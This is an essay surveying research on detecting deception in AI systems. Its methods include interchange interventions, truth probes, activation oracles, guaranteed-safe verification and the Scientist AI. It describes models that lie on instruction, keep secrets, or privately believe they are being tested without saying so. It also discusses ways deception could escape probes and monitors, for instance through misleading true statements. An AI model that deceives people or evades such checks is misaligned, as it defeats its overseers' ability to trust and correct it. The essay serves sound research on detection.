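$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=\mathcal{H}_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model, $x$ is an input and $\tau$ translates from the network to the simple model. On the left, we set some activations $I$ to the values $i$, run the network, and translate the result. On the right, we translate first, then make the corresponding intervention in the simple model. The two sides must agree for every input and every intervention.

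One of their tasks uses four objects. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does:

$$(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)$$

The natural guess is that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test this, we choose two inputs, a base and a source, and ask what would happen if the base had the source's value for "first pair matches".

| | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
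|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, B, C, C | No | Yes | False |
| Source: D, D, E, F | Yes | No | False |
| Base with the source's first value | Yes | Yes | True |

In the network, the swap has four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations in one layer.
2. Translate both sets of activations into the new coordinates.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for "first pair matches" with those from the source.
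4. Translate back and let the remaining layers finish.

If the network now answers True, the swap counts as a success. Both original answers were False, so the network can't pass this test by repeating one of them. The proportion of successful swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A score of 1 means the network always responded as the simple model predicted, and guessing on this task would give about 0.5.

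The remaining problem is to find the right coordinates. Earlier researchers assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons and tried one group after another. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and two neurons:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so its output is always correct.

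Suppose we guess that $h_1$ stores the first input. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy $h_1$ from the source. If the guess were right, both inputs would now count as true and the network would answer "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". The guess was wrong because each neuron mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the pair of activations by 20 degrees, each new coordinate equals one input. When we copy the first of these coordinates from the source, the original activations sum to 1.88 and the network answers "true".

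Their method, *distributed alignment search*, looks for such a rotation automatically. It gradually adjusts the rotation so that more swaps come out as the simple model predicts, and leaves the network unchanged. On the equality task, it scored 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. The best group of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

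Geiger and colleagues took the best of three runs and scored it on the same examples they had used for the search, so their comparison with a rival model is more informative than the perfect score. The rival model stores only the identity of the first object and leaves the remaining work to the last step. It also solves the task, but its scores in the first layer stayed near 0.5. The network therefore seems to compute whether the pairs match, as the researchers had guessed.

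Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a variable means. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. A variable for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car", scored 100%. But Geiger and colleagues could split the corresponding activations into two parts, one for each word, so BERT had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a supposed belief that the listener will be fooled might be only a record of the message and the listener.

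*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a much larger language model, using a version of the method that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The restriction to rotations matters because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

In the war game, swapping activations also can't show where a network stores its type if the network plays the signaller and always defends. A simple model of this network predicts that it will defend after every swap, and it does, so any group of activations would score 100% as the place where the type is stored. Researchers would have to find the type in a version of the game where it affects the action, such as one in which the target can never attack, and then read the same activations in the original game. This works only if the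 network stores its type in the same way in both games.

### Four standards for a belief

Even if some activations carry a variable, that variable may not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting a representation as a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees. They discuss these standards mainly in connection with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. A truth probe, for example, learns to tell true sentences from false ones by training on many labelled examples.

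*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs we read from a network be mostly true on subjects it should know about, because we credit a network with beliefs partly to explain why it succeeds, and mostly false beliefs would explain little. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built truth probes that seemed to do well, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth only in simple sentences.

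A representation should also be *coherent*, giving the same reading when someone rephrases a sentence and opposite readings for a sentence and its negation. Burns and colleagues (2022) used a form of coherence to train a probe without labels. We can check coherence without knowing the right answer. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the number is either even or odd. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this probe's readings also changed when they rephrased sentences with negations. Coherence alone would not be enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent without being what the network believes.

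*Uniformity* requires a network to represent truth the same way in every subject area. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence against it. The direction in a network's activations that separates true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is for our convenience, since a network could represent truth differently in each subject. But safety researchers still need it, because they can train a probe only where they know the answers, such as on the capitals of countries, and they want to use it to detect deception.

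The last standard is *use*, meaning that the network relies on the representation to produce its answer. Suppose someone asks the network whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers alter the network's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it represents the statement as false. If the network now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that is present but doesn't affect the answer. Marks and Tegmark ran this type of test on a network that only had to label statements as true or false.

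More realistic tests of use are difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the network's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help both a network whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive, but the two would write different things. Researchers therefore have to investigate beliefs and goals together.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise the more basic objection that a network trained only to predict text would have no beliefs, even if it contained an accurate model of the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but the states of such a network only need to predict text well, so a false state that does this is not defective. They think further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, as chatbot training often does. I doubt this matters much for detecting deception,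 because a state that guides misleading messages as a belief would is dangerous whether or not we call it a belief.

### What a check for deception would have to read

Thormann avoids the dispute about the word "belief" by defining two more general states, *g-belief* and *g-desire*, in terms of how they jointly cause behaviour. If a system g-believes p and g-desires q, the function of these states is to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. The two states must also be separable, meaning that changing either one enough would change the behaviour. A thermostat meets the definition because its measured temperature and its target can vary independently and together determine whether the heating comes on. An animal's warning call does not meet it if the same stimulus always triggers the call.

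The word "function" means that the states exist because a designer intended them to do this work or because training favoured them for doing it. They can still malfunction, which leaves room for false g-beliefs. With these terms, a system *strategically deceives* someone about a false proposition p if

- its behaviour causes the other agent to g-believe p, or prevents that agent from coming to g-believe that p is false;
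- the system itself g-believes that p is false; and
- the behaviour results from its g-desire for this effect on the other agent, together with its g-belief that the behaviour will achieve it.

Thormann's definition is stricter than the one Sahbane and colleagues used in the war game. A network that has learned that defending prevents attacks, but represents nothing about what the target believes, could count as a deceiver under the war game definition but not under Thormann's.

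A truth probe would reveal at most what the system believes about p. It would miss deception through true but misleading statements. A full check must also determine what the system expects its message to cause, what it thinks the listener believes, and what it values. Researchers have made uneven progress on these.

The system's belief about p is the best studied. Several groups have built probes that separate true from false statements, though with the problems described above. Other researchers have edited a network's stored facts so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. But Thormann points out that those researchers located the facts by a different method, so the successful edits do not show that networks use the information truth probes detect.

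The closest result on the listener's beliefs comes from Zhu, Zhang and Wang, whose work Thormann discusses. They gave language models stories in which a character comes to believe something, and trained a probe that could read both what the character believed and whether it was true. But the character is not the person receiving the model's message. Tools that read a model's representation of its actual user have so far recovered traits such as gender and occupation, rather than the user's beliefs about p.

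Evidence about what a system values mostly comes from models that researchers have told to deceive or given an incentive to do so. Yang, Sun and Buzsaki (2024) instructed models either to lie or to be honest about true and false statements, and could distinguish all four combinations of instruction and statement in the activations. In models capable of lying, the activations for true and false statements swapped places in the last layers when the instruction was to lie. Replacing these activations with those from honest runs made the models answer honestly. This is good evidence that the activations help cause the lie, but the goal came from the prompt, and the experiment reveals much less than the utilities that Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires.

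Thormann cites no experiment in which researchers have read a model's belief about how its own message will affect someone else's beliefs, but the draft proposes one. Researchers would train a probe to detect when another agent acquires a false belief, and check whether it responds at the end of a model's deceptive answer. They would then alter the activations the probe relies on and see whether the model became worse at deceiving.

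If this worked, it could also improve the test that gave a doubtful result in the translation case. With a reliable alignment map, the tester could change the model's representation of what the user already knows without changing the prompt. This might still disturb other things in the network, but the tester would not have to name the dangerous item.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Training a separate probe for every question is slow. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about activations. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers run the original model on a prompt, record some of its activations, and add them to the oracle's activations in an early layer while it processes a question such as "Is this statement true?"

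The oracles learned from about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. When a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

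These are clear improvements, but an oracle that misses the secret word four times out of five is too inaccurate to support a verdict of deception. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used no internals did better. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

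It can also be unclear what an oracle is reading, because *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people and then gave them only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without that training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time.

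The low scores may be only partly due to the oracles. The open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. By the standard of coherence, they probably had no stable beliefs for an oracle to find.

Researchers already ask oracles some questions that are close to what the definitions need. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They ask with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. An answer would bear directly on Jermyn's worry about systems that behave well only in tests.

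Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, without using questions, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies get a higher reward for a better reconstruction, so a description can be rewarded without being true. Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which Claude believed that it was being tested but did not say so. Because the descriptions can be false, these cases needed to be checked, and the researchers confirmed them by other methods.

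Large companies now put more effort into tools like these and less into complete explanations of their networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced this change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to support its production monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

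A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because people can investigate the cases it flags. The program that checked for deception in the war game had no margin for error, since a single wrong reading could have let a deceptive policy through.

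## The view that actions should be checked against a separate, trusted world model

A check that relies on interpreting a network's internals fails whenever the interpretation is wrong, so some researchers would check the network's outputs instead. They would predict each output's effects with a world model that people trust on independent grounds, and allow only outputs whose predicted effects are acceptable. Building inspectors similarly calculate whether a bridge will carry its load without considering what the architect believes.

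Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because testing can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Better engineering theory made bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

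### World model, specification and verifier

The guaranteed-safe design has three parts. A world model predicts the effects an AI system's output would have. A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how outputs relate to inputs, but most of the harm people worry about happens after the output.

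This approach requires people to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI system or how its developers trained it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of obtaining a world model and a specification by how much safety each method would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | None |
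| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | Human judges rate safety by intuition |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
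| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and humans audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalize |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

A system can combine a rigorous model of its own sensors with a looser model of the people around it. Nobody can model people both accurately and intelligibly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of ways a person might behave and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

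Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is reasonable, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could audit it. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Still, a safety guarantee based on the model holds only as far as the model is right, and a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task.

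### Harmful advice and advice believed to be harmful

Suppose we want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts. We could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. They expect a similar problem with a rule against lying.

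The two rules can give different results. A chatbot that recommends a herbal remedy without knowing that it interferes with the user's medicine breaks the first rule but obeys the second. For harm, the check against the trusted model matters most to the user. The same is true of collisions, data leaks and other outcomes whose definitions don't depend on what the agent believed.

Deception is different because Sahbane and colleagues' definition requires that the deceiver, S, does not believe the false proposition φ. If we replace S's beliefs with those of an accurate trusted model, this condition requires only that φ is false, which is already part of the definition. A chatbot that sincerely tells people there is a seahorse emoji, intending to influence what they do, could then count as a deceiver.

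A variant of the war game shows that the verdict on intention can also change. The signaller S still believes that the target T attacks exactly when S retreats, so S always defends. But this T never attacks, and the trusted model includes this fact. The payoffs are the same as before.

| | Expected utility in S's own model | Expected utility in the trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
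| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed when weak | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Does S intend "no attack"? | Yes, when weak | No |

In S's own model, as in the original game, S defends when weak to prevent an attack. In the trusted model, honesty gives S more utility even when no outcome is guaranteed, so the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies Ward and colleagues' inequality is empty, and S counts as intending nothing. Its bluff looks like a mistake that lowers its utility by 0.1. A verifier that used the trusted model to judge intentions would therefore approve a signaller that is trying to mislead.

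The trusted model still predicts the outcome correctly. This T earns 0.9 on average whatever S does, so the bluff does not harm it. A target that responds to the signal would earn 1 against an honest signaller but only 0.9 against one that always defends. If the world model allows for both kinds of target, and the specification forbids making a target worse off than honesty would, the verifier rejects the bluff. The verifier can therefore block the effects of deception without establishing intent to deceive, but it will also reject some policies that would not have harmed the actual target.

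We could keep the original meaning of deception by making S's beliefs a variable in the trusted model. But we would then have to infer that variable from S's behaviour or activations, which is what this approach was supposed to avoid.

### When the world model is itself a neural network

Robots often have to work in places whose physics nobody has written down. Engineers can train a network to compress camera images and other measurements into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and to predict how an action will change that state. This is a world model at Level 1. Its numbers have no labels, so a rule such as "don't hit the block" has to be translated into them.

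The usual solution is a classifier that learns from examples which latent states are unsafe. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use such a classifier to define failure, and warn that the world model's prediction errors can make the check overconfident in unsafe regions. They therefore estimate those errors while the robot is operating. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use held-out unsafe examples to set the classifier's threshold so that a new unsafe state should pass only with a small, chosen probability. They calibrate the world model's prediction errors in a similar way. The guarantees assume that the situations the robot meets resemble those used for calibration.

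Even a well-calibrated classifier can't use information that the latent state has lost. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove that if a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, any check based on that state and the proposed action must be wrong about one of them. They then test how much this matters in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed.

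Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was. The proposed action was safe in one scene of each pair and dangerous in the other. A check based on an ordinary world model never told the two scenes apart. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the success rate to only 10%. A separate network that they trained on safety labels alone told the scenes apart in 86% of the pairs.

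The check based on the ordinary world model had an average error rate in line with the 2% target, allowing 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but it allowed 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. It also refused so many safe actions that the ball reached only 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% when the check used the separate network. The exact figures come from one maze and one world model and may not carry over to others, but the proof applies to any check of this kind.

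A world model can lose information in this way because it is trained for something other than safety. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) explains that a state can be good enough to predict future observations and still omit distinctions that matter for choosing an action. A model trained only on observations may also fail to learn what would happen if someone acted differently. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's evaluation of another system is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that system. If the two share training data or internal representations, they may miss the same hazard.

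Several groups try to connect the latent state to something people can check. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) train additional models that translate latent predictions into physical motion, then test that motion against physical limits. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) restricts what the compressing network can represent, so that a proof about the latent state also holds for the original system.

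Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a verifier should certify the quality of the world model as well as compliance with the specification. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that use the shortcut. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda, and the verifier would need to detect where the data are sparse.

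Engineers who use a learned world model therefore still face much of the problem of reading a network. It is probably easier here, because they can retrain the world model until it represents the block, and nothing in its training rewards it for concealing hazards.

### A world model made of sentences

A world model can also avoid unlabelled numbers by using sentences as its variables. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for the Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero. The design's central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It would have no goals of its own, and people could use it to answer questions or check another AI's actions.

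Networks that learn to continue human text also learn to imitate the people who wrote it, including their mistakes and lies. The Scientist AI's training data would therefore record most sentences as claims. A sentence X in a document would become "source S asserted X", with details such as the date. This record can be true even when X is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society did state in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, although it isn't. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would appear as plain facts.

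The Predictor then has to account for these claims. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain why S asserted X, and it must always include "X is true". If many independent sources report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation may be that it does. The flat-Earth claim conflicts with so much other evidence that "X is true" should receive a very low probability. People could later ask the Predictor about "X is true" directly, instead of asking what someone would say about X.

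Training aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from updating a set of initial assumptions $P_0$ on the data $D_n$:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement and $x$ is any context that comes with the query. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answers match these probabilities exactly.

Bengio and colleagues show that, with enough computation, confident errors become rare. In one version of their result, an answer is overconfident if the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The share of such answers shrinks towards zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, and whether they do is most of what one would want to know.

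Bengio and colleagues also use "honest" differently from Friedl and colleagues, comparing an answer with the posterior rather than with the agent's own subjective model. Their definition therefore doesn't require anyone to find the network's beliefs. But the network could infer something in its hidden layers, never report it, and still meet Bengio and colleagues' standard. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a network to report the information it holds, which is also the subject of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

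The argument for honesty rests on several more assumptions:

- The initial assumptions leave room for a correct causal model of the world, and the data reveal enough to identify what matters in it.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the initial assumptions in order to steer the predictions.
- Explanations that involve facts about the world fit the data better than explanations that involve only who said what.
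- The sentence "X is true" comes to mean to the Predictor what it means to people.
- Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about.

I worry most about what the Predictor will take "X is true" to mean. On many subjects, nearly all the evidence is what people have said, so the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "informed people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect a shared meaning to develop because the same statement has to fit with measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They recommend testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. They have not yet specified an algorithm for converting documents into claims, so the full design has not been built yet.

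To check another AI's action, the Predictor would estimate how much it raises the odds of a harm that the designers have named, compared with doing nothing. The system would block the action if the increase was above a threshold. A dangerous Predictor would be one that underestimated harm often enough, or badly enough, to let a disaster happen. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces one:

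$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by training loss, before training has favoured some over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. The argument for a small product is that a major disaster would require many coordinated underestimates, and training doesn't reward coordinating them. The bound doesn't cover mistakes due to missing data, and it measures danger against the posterior, which could itself be wrong.

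Another agent's beliefs and intentions can also be variables in this model. Bengio and colleagues class them as unobservable, so the Predictor could only estimate the probability that a given system intends to deceive. This would preserve the original meaning of the definitions, but people would have few cases with known answers to check those probabilities against.

### Whether current models give consistent probabilities

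The Predictor could answer a question directly or work through possible explanations and average the results. The two answers should agree, because the law of total probability says that

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible explanations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether current language models obey this law without any special training.

In one of the test questions, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees how often some of them have been right before. From this information, the probability that one particular newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore

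$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374\approx0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The score is the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p) between the direct answer and the one calculated from the other answers. If the direct answer were 0.40 and the calculated one 0.307, the score would be about 0.41.

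Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some questions came in three wordings, to separate answers that change with the wording from inconsistencies that persist.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
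| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two best models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, and their gaps varied about equally with the wording. Asking several times and averaging would help with GLM, whose gaps scattered around zero, but would leave part of Gemini's inconsistency because its gaps scattered around other values. The persistent gaps are less certain than the average gaps, and only those for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku were statistically distinguishable from zero. Longer reasoning did not make answers more consistent.

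Every model did well on simple calculations where the prompt gave all the numbers. The largest gaps came from claims with several parts, where the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words. Real questions about whether an action would cause harm are likely to be more like these multi-part claims.

Answers with large gaps also tended to be less accurate, so a gap can flag an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the right one. A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is reliable, because GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap, although part of that error reflects how it converted words such as "usually" into numbers.

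The main comparison used only 90 questions, and no model had received the Scientist AI's training. The results are therefore better evidence about using today's models as trusted predictors than about the design itself. For that use, Potash warns that a system that combines a model's probabilities will inherit the model's persistent inconsistencies. These inconsistencies differ from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove them.

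### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the guaranteed-safe approach. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

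By late November 2025, ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, having decided to do so shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA probably wouldn't have found a suitable applicant.

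The programme's second thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this machine-learning work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. ARIA also stopped treating early international agreement on gatekeepers as a main goal, because this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

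ARIA kept the basic method, in which AI systems and people write models, specifications and proofs together, and a small trusted program checks the proofs. A specification could still limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, is a good precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including when it was installed on a helicopter.

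ARIA attributes the pivot to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the pivot is not evidence that the method fails. But the new focus favours problems for which the world model and specification are fairly easy to write. Ammann's listed applications include cryptographic software, energy grids and clinical trials. None concerns what a chatbot may tell its users, where definitions of deception would matter most.

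Ammann also notes that, as AI takes over more of the proving, people's trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The trusted program can catch a false proof, but it can't check whether the specification describes what people wanted. If an AI helps to write the specification, people again have reason to care whether that AI is trying to mislead them.

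## The view that safety should not be defined by beliefs and intentions

Some researchers doubt that examining a network's parts can settle whether it is trying to mislead anyone, however good the tools become. Interpretability research describes circuits, the groups of connected components inside a network, whereas beliefs and intentions describe the whole system, and each belief may not have its own circuit. If many beliefs don't, a definition of safety that refers to them may require measurements nobody can make, which is a reason to look for definitions that don't refer to beliefs.

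### Predicting a system by treating it as an agent

The argument relies on Dennett's account of belief. We could predict a chess program's moves by tracing the electrical currents in the computer, which is hopeless in practice, or by studying its code. We could also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the program as an agent with beliefs and goals. If we suppose that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, we can predict that it will move the queen, even if we have never seen the code. On Dennett's view, the program has that belief to the extent that such predictions succeed.

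The predictions depend on beliefs, desires and actions being linked, so that someone who knows two of them can often guess the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that such guesses are harder to make about language models than about animals. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. Researchers still disagree about what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

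The stance also leaves some details of a belief open. Someone may believe their keycard is at home but have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

Many formal models of agents already rely on the intentional stance. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alignment of Language Agents* that researchers can model a system as pursuing an objective without finding that objective anywhere in its physical workings, as long as the model predicts the system's behaviour well. The utilities in a causal influence model therefore give us no reason to expect matching parts in the network.

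### Why there may be no deception feature

An intentional description sometimes matches a network's internals in a simple way. Some language models have a "refusal direction" in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request. Engineers can measure activity along that direction instead of asking whether the model has decided to refuse. Deception might not work like this, but if it did, it would be fairly easy to detect.

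A network might store the same fact in three overlapping ways and use a different one depending on the question's wording. Or it might have no variable for deception, only variables for simpler states that together produce it. Researchers could still detect deception, but they would first have to work out how the simpler states combine.

Checking for deception would be much harder if no part of the network corresponded to it. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and exposes an enemy piece to attack from another piece behind it, and opponents can learn to expect this. But the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, because each one may result from a separate search that favoured that move. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* calls such patterns *tacit*. It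 considers this exact mechanism unlikely in language models, but suggests that models which reason in activations instead of words might have something similar.

Sceptics compare the search for a deception feature to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a *category mistake*. In Ryle's example, a visitor sees a university's colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these places are organized, not another building. If deception is likewise the way a network's parts work together, even a complete list of the parts would not include it.

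A pattern can be real and useful even if no separate part of the system corresponds to it. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep their shape. People can predict where a glider will go without calculating every cell, even though the rules apply only to individual cells.

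Sceptics also worry that researchers could explain most of a network and still miss strategic deception if it depends on the part they have not explained.

### Replies to the category-mistake argument

Critics reply that "category mistake" is too strong. They argue that the deceptive answers must come from somewhere in the network, even if all of it is involved, and that narrowing the source to half of the network would already be progress. They also point to experiments such as those of Yang, Sun and Buzsaki, in which a model's activations reflected both whether a statement was true and whether the model had instructions to lie about it.

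A more ambitious reply is to build a detector without solving the general problem. If researchers could read a network's factual beliefs from its activations, they could flag every case in which it writes the opposite of what it believes. If strategic deception always involves lying, a network that never triggered the detector would not be strategically deceptive.

This plan has several gaps. The evidence that researchers can read beliefs mostly concerns fixed facts, such as which country Paris is in. They might not be able to read beliefs that matter more, such as that a safeguard is adequate or that a program has no security flaws. The detector would also have to work out which belief each output bears on. And a network could mislead people without lying, either by telling them what they want to hear regardless of whether it is true, or by carefully choosing which true statements to make.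 As a partial remedy, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests asking the model follow-up questions and applying the detector to its answers. A model that had misled someone with a true statement might then have to lie to hide the deception.

Sceptics accept that some intentional states correspond to simple internal ones, and that deception might be one of them. They also accept that a probe might detect deception without anyone understanding how intentional and algorithmic descriptions fit together. But someone would still have to label the probe's training examples as deceptive or honest, which requires an intentional description. The sceptics' critics accept that a general account of how intentional states relate to algorithms is a long way off.

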